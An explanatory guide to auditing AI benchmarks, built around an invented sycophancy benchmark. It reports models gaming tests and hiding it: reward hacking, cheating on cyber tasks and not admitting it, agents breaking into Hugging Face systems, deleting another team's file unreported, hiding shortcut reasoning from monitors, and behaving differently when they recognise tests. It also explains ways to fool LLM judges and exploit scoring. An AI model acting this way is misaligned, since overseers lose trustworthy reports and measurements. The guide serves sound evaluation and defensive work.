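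Ganhotra cites a more direct measurement by Riddell, Ni and Cohan. On two older programming benchmarks, models did better on the problems most similar to their training text than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. These gaps may overstate the effect of having trained on similar text, because problems that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, having found fewer and milder signs of contamination on it, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after finding that about 30% of the public problems were broken. Ganhotra criticises the company for not publishing which problems it had judged faulty in either benchmark, because outsiders would need that list to recalculate the scores. He wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes the results of manual reviews, checks for leaks and a separate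 score on the cleaner items.

A reviewer can adapt OpenAI's method to sycophancy. The reviewer shows A the first half of each public conversation, asks it to continue word for word, and does the same with unpublished conversations by the same writers. If A reproduces only the public ones, it was probably trained on them. If it reproduces neither, that is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on the public ones, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

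### Training on similar cases

A developer can also inflate a score by training on items that resemble the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, so developers did not have an equal opportunity to train on it. LMArena replied that the result does not apply to its own leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items marked by an LLM judge. The sycophancy benchmark is also a fixed set with an LLM judge, which makes the experiment more relevant to it.

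Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide the clearest evidence about behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic used three fictional tests in which an AI agent can pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage of research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They then generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on responses in which it did not take the bait:

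| Training data | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good actions | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good actions and ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit covering many other situations, and found that training on the similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in them. A reader who knew only the test results would have concluded that the problem was almost solved. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it overall.

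The model improved just as much on the three tests after training on about a twenty-eighth as much data, made up of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. It also did better on an older version of the audit. Good test results can therefore reflect either a narrow or a broad improvement, and distinguishing the two requires a different kind of test.

The released models fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail in them. In situations very different from that training, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

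Training can also hide a behaviour from a test by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

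If the 26% rise means 26% more shortcuts, then every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. A benchmark that searched the reasoning for admissions would have recorded a large improvement even though the model was behaving worse. This was a single small run that was not part of any released model. But in a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation.

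### Testing the models on new conversations

To check A's score for inflation, a reviewer commissions 200 new conversations of the same kind and runs both models on them:

| | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 public conversations | 12% | 16% | −4 points |
| 200 new conversations | 21% | 17% | +4 points |
| Change | +9 points | +1 point | +8 points |

A's score is much worse on the new conversations, but this alone does not show that the public score was inflated. The new beliefs might be more tempting, or the writers might have made the users more insistent. B is the control for such differences. If B's score had risen from 16% to 25%, the new conversations would probably be harder. It rose by only 1 point, so they seem to be about as hard as the old ones, and A's worse score needs an explanation specific to A.

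The 8-point change could still be chance. With the paired method and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, the gap has a standard error of 1.74 points on the public conversations and 2.77 on the new ones. The two sets are independent, so the standard error of the change is

√(1.74² + 2.77²) = 3.3 points.

The change is 2.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 14.4 points. Without pairing, the standard error would be √(2.45² + 3.92²) = 4.6 points, and the change would not be significant (z = 1.7).

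The paired result is good evidence that A's advantage on the public conversations was inflated. The 4-point gap on the new conversations is only 1.4 standard errors, so the result isn't evidence that A is more sycophantic than B. Choosing the luckiest of ten versions would account for about 2 of the 8 points in the earlier example. Contamination or chance variation could account for the rest, and the result can't establish what the developer intended.

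B is a useful control only if its own developer did not train it on the public conversations. If both models had been trained on them, both might score 9 points worse on the new conversations, and the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the new ones were harder. Several control models are safer than one. The best control is a model released before the benchmark was published, since it cannot have been trained on the benchmark's items.

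The benchmark's makers can make the check much stronger by holding back some conversations from the start. If they write 600 conversations together, publish a random 400 and keep the other 200 private, the two sets differ only by chance. Conversations written a year later may differ from the published ones in subject or style, and these differences may affect A and B unequally.

With 200 new conversations, the check has about a 69% chance of detecting a true change of 8 points, and with about 300 it has an 80% chance. However many new conversations are added, the 400 public ones still contribute 1.74 points of standard error, so the check will often miss inflation of less than about 5 points.

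Testing with new conversations in the same form can also fail to detect training on similar items. Kutasov and colleagues trained on scenarios that were separate from the test, and the test score still fell to about 1%. A reviewer who wrote more scenarios of that type would probably have found a similar rate. Some of the new items should therefore take a different form. A user might ask for help with a leaflet that recommends antibiotics for colds, or repeat the mistake over several turns. If A does well on new short chats but much worse than B on these items, its improvement was narrow.

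### Hidden and renewed items

Benchmark makers can try to prevent inflation by keeping the items secret. NIST, the US standards institute, began to offer this as a service in the summer of 2026 through its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, which tests models on data that developers cannot see. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that researchers can submit their own datasets to learn how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models to compare them with others.

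NIST's AI model evaluation programme cannot yet help with sycophancy. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme is voluntary and will start with models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, with language tests to follow. NIST warns that results from the first few datasets may not predict performance in real applications.

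Developers can see hidden test items even when the benchmark's makers keep them safe. Singh and colleagues note that companies that run their own models for Chatbot Arena receive every prompt visitors send to those models. Similarly, a reviewer who sends 200 hidden conversations to A through its developer's servers has shown them to the developer. The reviewer should get the developer to promise not to keep them, run the model independently, or treat the conversations as no longer secret after the first use.

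Hidden items are also harder to check for mistakes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, describes evaluators who hide some or all of their methods. If such an evaluator's scoring rule had faults like those in SWE-bench Verified, outsiders would have little chance of finding them. The makers of the sycophancy benchmark could let an independent reviewer read the hidden conversations under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the conversations when they retire them from the benchmark.

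For items that have to be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and *canary strings*. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the makers of a benchmark put in every file, so that developers can find those files and remove them from their training data. A model that can recite the string has probably been trained on a file that contained it. Canary strings reduce accidental contamination, but they depend on the developer's cooperation, so they do not stop a developer who wants to cheat. They also fail when somebody copies the conversations without the string, translates them or discusses them on a forum.

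Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, cast doubt on how much secrecy achieves. Their study, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, covers 60 language benchmarks. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so similarly that it can no longer tell them apart. The researchers measure this with an index,

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is close to 1 when that difference is small compared with SE. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated (S of at least 0.7), and saturation did not differ significantly between private and public benchmarks.

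The comparison is weak because only four of the benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 7% to 93%. The study found no difference between private and public benchmarks, but this does not establish that they saturate equally fast.

The figure of 29 also depends on an unusual choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test with n items had only √n. The 400 sycophancy conversations would count as 20. If the best model resisted 88% of the mistaken beliefs and the fifth-best 84%, S would be 0.88, which is highly saturated. With all 400 counted, S would be 0.07. When the researchers counted every item, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

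Saturation is a different problem from inflation. Scores can converge because developers trained on the items or because all the models have become good at the task. Keeping the items secret prevents only the first cause. Hidden items may therefore saturate too, but they are still useful for checking whether a public score is inflated.

The study also examined how long benchmarks stay useful. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, though the trend was not significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as items are added. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues recommend replacing items regularly and deciding in advance when to retire a benchmark.

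Replacing a benchmark's conversations makes it harder to compare models over time. If this year's conversations are more likely to elicit sycophancy than last year's, a new model may look worse than an old one that was equally sycophantic. The benchmark's makers can link the scores by keeping some hidden conversations in every edition, as testers do with anchor items across languages, or they can run the older models again on the new set.

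### When rankings survive

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks can be useful even when nobody should trust the scores. In his essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he points out that statisticians advised researchers to lock test data away, but researchers put it on the internet and competed on it for years. Image recognition made enormous progress, even though by Goodhart's law this practice should have failed.

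Hardt's explanation is that the *rankings* of models carried over from one dataset to another, although their accuracy did not. More than 15,000 papers used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, and popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers later built the dataset ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they retrained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order.

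On the sycophancy benchmark, this would mean that inflation does not change the ranking if it affects all models about equally. If A and B had true rates of 16% and 20% and both developers' preparations removed 4 points, the published rates of 12% and 16% would be too low, but A would still rank ahead of B. A customer could use the result to choose the better model, but not to learn how often A confirms a dangerous belief.

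The argument fails when developers prepare their models unequally, as Hardt himself stresses. Language models train on huge collections of web text, and nobody outside the developer knows how much of it resembles the test. He likens comparing such models to judging students who have practised different amounts for an exam. In the example with new conversations, model A lost 9 points and model B lost 1, which reversed their ranking.

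Language-model rankings appear to be less stable than image-recognition rankings. Zhang (2026) reports work with Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt that compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 language models. The average agreement between benchmarks, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.52. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

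Rankings also become unstable when a benchmark combines several tasks. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on two tests, and models A and B tie because each wins one. Now add a weak model C, which comes last on the test A won and second, ahead of A, on the test B won. A's places are now first and third, and B's are second and first, so B leads even though neither A nor B has changed. Hardt argues that every method of combining rankings involves trade-offs of this sort, and that they become more severe as the tasks become more diverse.

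*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), by Zhang and his co-authors, proposes a remedy for unequal preparation. The tester trains every model on the same relevant data before the test. This made the rankings more consistent. Zhang and his co-authors speculate that some of the original disagreement between rankings reflected how much each model had trained on each kind of task.

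The remedy suits tests of ability better than tests of behaviour. Training A and B on conversations that correct mistaken users would change the tendency the reviewer wants to measure, and both might then score close to zero. The reviewer would learn which model is easier to train out of endorsing mistakes, but a customer needs to know how the models on sale behave. A reviewer who wants to correct for unequal preparation in a behavioural benchmark therefore has to leave the models as they are and change the test conversations.

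## Testing the scoring for loopholes

New conversations can expose a model that trained on the old ones, but they do little to expose faults in the scoring. If the judge passes some kinds of sycophantic reply, a model that gives such replies will score well on any set of conversations. This can happen without any misconduct by the developer, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned high marks, and a model may find an easier way to earn them than behaving as the test intended. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

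### Trivial responders

The easiest check is to score programs that follow one fixed rule whatever the user says. On the invented sycophancy benchmark, a program that returns only blank replies scores a perfect 0%, as does one that contradicts everyone, because a blank reply contains no endorsement. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the blank reply in a checklist for makers of AI agent benchmarks. If a blank reply scores above zero on a task, that task's scoring is faulty. The sycophancy benchmark fails the equivalent test because it counts a blank reply as non-sycophantic in all 400 conversations.

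Blank replies also occur by accident. If model A's server had timed out in 80 conversations and the benchmark had counted these as passes, A's 48 endorsements would be 12% of all 400 conversations but 15% of the 320 actual replies. A reviewer should ask how many replies were blank or cut off, and how the benchmark's makers counted them.

To expose programs of this kind, the makers can add 400 conversations in which the user is right. A reply fails one of these if it doesn't confirm what the user said. The combined error is the average of the two failure rates,

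E = (w + r)/2,

where w is the share of wrong users whom the model endorses and r is the share of right users whom it fails to confirm. A program that agrees with a fixed share q of users, whether or not they are right, has w = q and r = 1 − q, so its combined error is always 50%.

| | User wrong: endorses | User right: fails to confirm | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts everyone | 0% | 100% | 50% |
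| Agrees with everyone | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Sends everyone a blank or evasive reply | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Model A | 12% | 9% | 10.5% |
| Model B | 16% | 3% | 9.5% |

In these invented results, A endorses fewer mistakes than B but disputes or evades more true statements. The 1-point gap in combined error has a standard error of about 1.5 points when calculated without pairing, so it is too small to tell the models apart. The makers should publish both rates as well as the average.

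Averaging the two sets' failure rates matters when the sets differ in size. If the makers added only 100 conversations in which the user is right and pooled them with the 400 in which the user is wrong, the program that contradicts everyone would fail 20% of the conversations and the one that agrees with everyone would fail 80%.

The two sets also need similar wording. If the users who were wrong sounded insistent and those who were right sounded relaxed, a model could do well by contradicting anyone who insists. The makers can prevent this by writing the conversations in pairs that differ only in the factual claim. For example, one user might say that antibiotics work against colds and the other that they work against strep throat.

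### Replies that get past the judge

Scoring rules also produce errors on replies that are neither blank nor repetitive. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example from WebArena, a test of agents that use websites. An agent was asked for the duration of a route and answered "45 + 8 minutes". WebArena marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes.

An LLM judge can make a similar mistake about sycophancy. Suppose people have identified 50 replies that endorse a user's false belief, and the judge flags 45 of them. The reviewer adds a sentence to each, such as "Everyone is different, so do check with a doctor", which leaves the endorsement in place. If the judge now flags only 20, its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 40%. At a true rate of 8.2% and a specificity of 95%, A's reported rate would be

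0.40 × 8.2% + 0.05 × 91.8% = 7.9%

if all its replies contained such a sentence, compared with 12% if none did. Users would receive the same bad advice in both cases. A model could pick up this habit without anyone planning it, if its developer used a similar judge to grade replies during training.

The reviewer should also add a friendly sentence to replies that correct the user and check whether the judge starts to flag them. The checklist by Wang and colleagues lists several defences for LLM judges. Benchmark makers can clearly separate the reply from the judge's instructions, have the judge assess specific claims instead of the whole text, and compare its verdicts with the results of simple rules.

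### An automated search for flaws

AI agents offer many more opportunities for reward hacking than chatbots do, because they can run programs and change files. From past incidents, Wang and colleagues identified eight recurring kinds of flaw:

| Flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scoring program share an environment |
| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the reference answers |
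| Unsafe input | The scoring program executes material from the agent |
| Persuadable judge | An LLM judge may treat text in an answer as an instruction |
| Loose matching | The scoring accepts answers that merely resemble the right one |
| Gaps in logic | The scoring checks something easier than the real task |
| Misplaced trust | The scoring relies on results that the agent could alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require |

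They then built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent first works out how the scoring operates and searches it for the eight kinds of flaw. It then tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. It must run the benchmark through the official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task. It reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Poor isolation and misplaced trust were the most common causes of the near-perfect scores. A reviewer with little time should therefore examine the shared scoring system before individual items.

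These results show that a model could exploit the scoring, but only the run records can show whether a published score on one of the nine benchmarks was obtained that way. The researchers also rated persuadable judges among the less severe flaws, but only one of the ten benchmarks relied on an LLM judge for part of its marking. The same flaw could matter much more on the sycophancy benchmark, where a judge marks every reply.

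A coding agent patched the benchmarks, and nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when the researchers ran BenchJack again, it found new ones, and the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought that share below 10% on those four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, a test of desktop computing. The researchers had picked the four because they responded best to the first repair, so the others would probably do worse. Even where the share fell to zero, there may be exploits that BenchJack did not find.

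Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks that run the agent and the scoring program in the same process need a new design, because patches can't separate the two. Poolside, which develops AI models, reports a similar experience in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. Its engineers easily fixed one loophole their own agent had used, then found several more layers of loopholes, the deepest of which they could not remove by repairing the benchmark.

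Poor isolation can also harm people not involved in the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Scoring can also mark good work as a failure. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking (Spearman correlation 0.958). Benchmark makers should number each version so that nobody compares scores from before a repair with scores from after it.

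### Auditing the run records

After closing a loophole, reviewers still have to read the run records, which are logs of what an agent wrote and did during each attempt, to find out whether a model used it. They also need a rule for deciding what counts as cheating. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, has an unusually explicit one. In that study, 14 models each made eight attempts at each of 26 tasks, or 2,912 attempts in all.

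The researchers count an *exploit attempt* only if the agent acted to raise its score without doing the intended work and its commands show that purpose. Attempts that failed, or that the agent later reversed, still count. An agent's stated reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because the amount of visible reasoning varies widely between models. LLM reviewers read every record, and every counted finding also passed a manual check.

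The audit found exploit attempts in 38 of the 2,912 records (1.3%). Eight had earned some credit, which the researchers set to zero. This lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points and did not change the rankings. The researchers also list 11 borderline cases, such as measuring progress with an edited copy of a checking program, but do not include them in the count.

The choice of definition affects the rate about as much as chance does. In ten of the 38 records, a program returned stored examples instead of working from new drawings, which the researchers call the least clear-cut kind of attempt. The rate is 1.0% without these ten records and 1.7% with the 11 borderline cases added to the 38. The ordinary 95% interval for 38 out of 2,912 is 0.9% to 1.7%. The definition also affects which model looks worst. Gemini 4 Argon has the most attempts under the published rule, with 11, but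 without the ten records Beam 1.0 has the most, with nine to Argon's eight.

Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supports the decision not to rely on stated reasoning. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated in some runs, but models often did not mention it in their reasoning. When testers asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

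Checking by hand removes false accusations but does not find cases that the LLM reviewers missed. AISI therefore tested its automated monitor on examples of cheating that people had found, and treats its rates as lower bounds. This test could still miss kinds of cheating that nobody has noticed yet. An auditor can estimate how many cases the monitor missed by reading a random sample of the records it cleared. If 300 such records from OWE-Bench contained no exploit, the true rate among cleared records could still be as high as 1%, or about 29 cases in addition to the 38 already counted.

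Wang and colleagues cite research which found that failures often become detectable only when auditors analyse records together. An agent that gives an unusual correct answer once may have worked it out, but the same answer in dozens of runs suggests a common source.

### Why audits disagree

Audits of the same benchmark can find very different rates of cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs. A study called Meerkat found cheating by four models, in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, found it in 37.1% of successful runs under ordinary instructions.

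NIST's percentage and Meerkat's have different denominators. If 9% of runs succeed and 3.4% of those involve cheating, then 0.3% of all runs involve cheating, so the two percentages could describe the same behaviour. Kouremetis's figure has the same denominator as Meerkat's but is far higher. Newer models, internet access and a stricter definition could each contribute to the difference. NIST identified four solutions found through internet searches, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and none by the other models it checked.

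In Kouremetis's study, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average under ordinary instructions, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions, but this could be chance. Each of the 22 models attempted each of the 23 tasks only once under each of three sets of instructions (1,518 runs in total), so one extra case of cheating would raise a model's rate by more than 4 points.

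### False positives and disputed cases

When cheating is rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. If 38 of 2,912 records contain an exploit attempt, a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% would flag about 34 of them, along with 57 records that contain no attempt, so only 37% of its flags would be correct. Setting the score to zero in every flagged run would therefore penalise more honest runs than dishonest ones.

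Reading the flagged records corrects many of these errors, but people can still disagree about what the rules allowed. AISI observes that models often described actions as permitted when AISI had classed them as cheating, perhaps through genuine misunderstanding. A reviewer should therefore check whether the task stated the rule the agent broke. NIST advises evaluators to close loopholes and set clear rules in the instructions, though the right fix depends on the benchmark. It also recommends publishing the run records, or at least the method for reviewing them if the records must stay secret.

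When a score on a public leaderboard has been gamed, the maintainers also have to decide whether the model or the company that submitted it was responsible. Under Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, a run scores zero if the model exploits a loophole, for example by finding a solution on the internet. If the submitter alters the benchmark or gives its agent information about particular tasks, the maintainers remove the entire entry.

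The maintainers published several cases with the companies' explanations. OpenBlock changed the time limits in an early submission and said it had not known this was against the rules. It later stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, and apologised publicly after the maintainers removed the entry. QuantFlow's agent received the test files for each task, which the company called an accident. The maintainers removed the entry but invited the company to submit again.

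ForgeCode's case is harder to classify. Its agent begins each task by writing a file of notes, and in several runs it copied a solution from the internet into that file. The maintainers scored those runs as zero and left the entry in place. Outsiders can assess this decision because the announcement describes what happened, which they could not have done from a corrected score alone.

Under the new rules, an AI judge examines every successful run, and submitters can challenge its findings. The maintainers also promised to release the judge so that companies can check their runs before submitting. This makes the process fairer, but a company could also use it to select runs whose cheating the judge fails to detect. Checking only successful runs is enough to correct scores, but it would not measure how often a model tries to cheat, because it would miss failed attempts to cheat.

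A reviewer can reduce disputes by having two people classify each flagged run independently, without knowing which model produced it, and by publishing how often they agree. The reviewer should also publish the score with and without the disputed runs. If the ranking is the same either way, the reviewer doesn't need to resolve every dispute.

### Cheating rates as a behavioural measure

A benchmark can also measure cheating itself. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark that scores 20 models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

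These scores need the same checks as a sycophancy score, beginning with the definition. According to Faisal, it covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was using and did not report this. Such an agent may be careless rather than inclined to fool a scorer. A customer would want to know which, so separate rates for the three kinds of conduct would help.

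The number of scenarios also limits precision. In the worst case, a model always cheats in some scenarios and never in others, which makes the standard error of a rate m equal to √(m(1 − m)/25). That is 9.7 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.8 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The 62-point gap between them is too large for these errors to explain, but smaller gaps are less certain. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives a rate of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The standard error of that rate could be as high as 4 points, so only scenario-by-scenario results could show whether the model differs from GPT-6.2 Astra.

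Other measures of cheating may give different results. InternetUA reports that Grok 4.7 cheated at a rate of 50.9% on Gray Swan's benchmark. On OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues' published counts for the other models imply that Grok made at most three attempts to cheat in 208 runs, or 1.4%. Both figures could be correct, because Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly and its scenarios may encourage cheating more. But neither figure would predict the other, and a customer could not use either to predict how often Grok would cheat on the customer's own work.

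Experiments confirm that the setting affects how often models cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested six models in teams whose members could see one another's submissions. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Models may also cheat less when they suspect they are being tested.

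Some researchers avoid having to judge intent by designing tasks that provide evidence of cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) contains planted loopholes whose use a program can detect, since both people and LLM judges can be unreliable. NIST describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made tasks impossible to complete honestly, so that any success proves cheating. More capable models generally cheated more on these tasks, whereas AISI found no clear trend with capability in its cybersecurity tests.

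Both methods make cheating easy to count, but they cover only planted loopholes or impossible tasks. An agent that cheats on an impossible task may not cheat on a solvable one. Before using the measured cheating rates to choose between models, a reviewer would need to check whether they predict how often the same models cheat on ordinary, solvable work.

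## Checking whether models behave differently under test

Model A endorsed 12% of the mistaken beliefs in the benchmark's 400 conversations. It may endorse more with real users if it corrects people more readily when a conversation looks like a test. Researchers call it *evaluation awareness* when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. They infer this from the model's written reasoning, its answers to questions about its situation, or patterns in its internal activity.

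Evaluation awareness threatens tests of behaviour more than most tests of ability. A model that recognises a sycophancy test can pass just by contradicting the user, which it could already do, but recognising a mathematics exam doesn't spare it from solving the problems. Good behaviour in a test is therefore evidence about ordinary use only if the model would behave the same way without signs of a test.

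A model that recognises a test of ability can also score higher if it can get hold of the answers. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers. According to a summary under the same title, this happened in two runs, and most of the 11 tainted answers among 1,266 problems came from ordinary leaks. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the model still solved eight of them, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

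### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and can mention it without behaving any differently. Each of these needs its own evidence.

In the best-known early study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an 83% chance of rating a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real interaction, compared with 92% for people. The study showed that models could often recognise a test when asked, but not that they would consider the possibility unprompted or act on it.

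Williams and colleagues later compared three measures on GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each complete record and judged whether it came from a test or real use. A monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Another monitor looked for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how the model is graded or overseen.

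| | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests of scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 could identify almost every test when asked, but in the scheming tests it mentioned being in an alignment test only about a quarter of the time. The monitor was looking for suspicion of an alignment test, and it recorded zero for programming and mathematics. Those were tests of ability, so the model may still have recognised that the problems were not real users' requests.

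### What the measures miss

Asking a model whether a conversation is a test suggests the idea to it. In the OpenAI study, the copy that answered this question had also read the whole record, whereas the model under test had to respond before the conversation was complete. The copy's judgements relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. This measure helps test designers see how easy it is to tell a test from real use, but it can't show what the model considered while replying.

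A model may state that it suspects it is being tested, but a monitor can detect this only if it recognises the words the model uses. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines how such reasoning developed while the company trained its o3 model. The model came to use words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading it, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice.

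Training can also reduce how often a model mentions the grader in its reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model can falsify a log to hide readings above a permitted limit. Between a late stage of capability training and release, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to reason about the grader without saying so. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that they cannot yet tell which.

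A fall in stated suspicion therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognises fewer tests. The news site Forkast reported in July 2026 that the testing company Apollo Research had found stated awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from an earlier version of GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored better than its predecessor on stated awareness, but further analysis suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding from the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

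A rise in comments about being tested can also mislead. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more such comments than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals, and to how the model phrased them, than to a large change in its reasoning about tests.

Researchers can look for a model's unspoken awareness of being tested in its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that trains one copy of a model to turn activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations. The website Live in the Future reports that the method revealed unspoken awareness on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, 16% of tests involving destructive code, and less than 1% of real conversations. The text is a translation by another model, though, and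 may be wrong. Even an accurate translation would not show that the awareness affected the reply.

### How common awareness has become

A model's stated awareness of being tested can grow without anyone training for it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests during o3's capability training, which included no alignment tasks. Metagaming also increased in tests where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain its growth.

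*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes tests by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Within a few months, Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from near zero to close to that of American models, among which Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%. The title claims more than this evidence shows, because a model can recognise a test without gaming it.

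The highest recent figure comes from the UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), which reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model did not necessarily conclude that it was being tested, and the figure does not show how it would have behaved if it had not considered the possibility.

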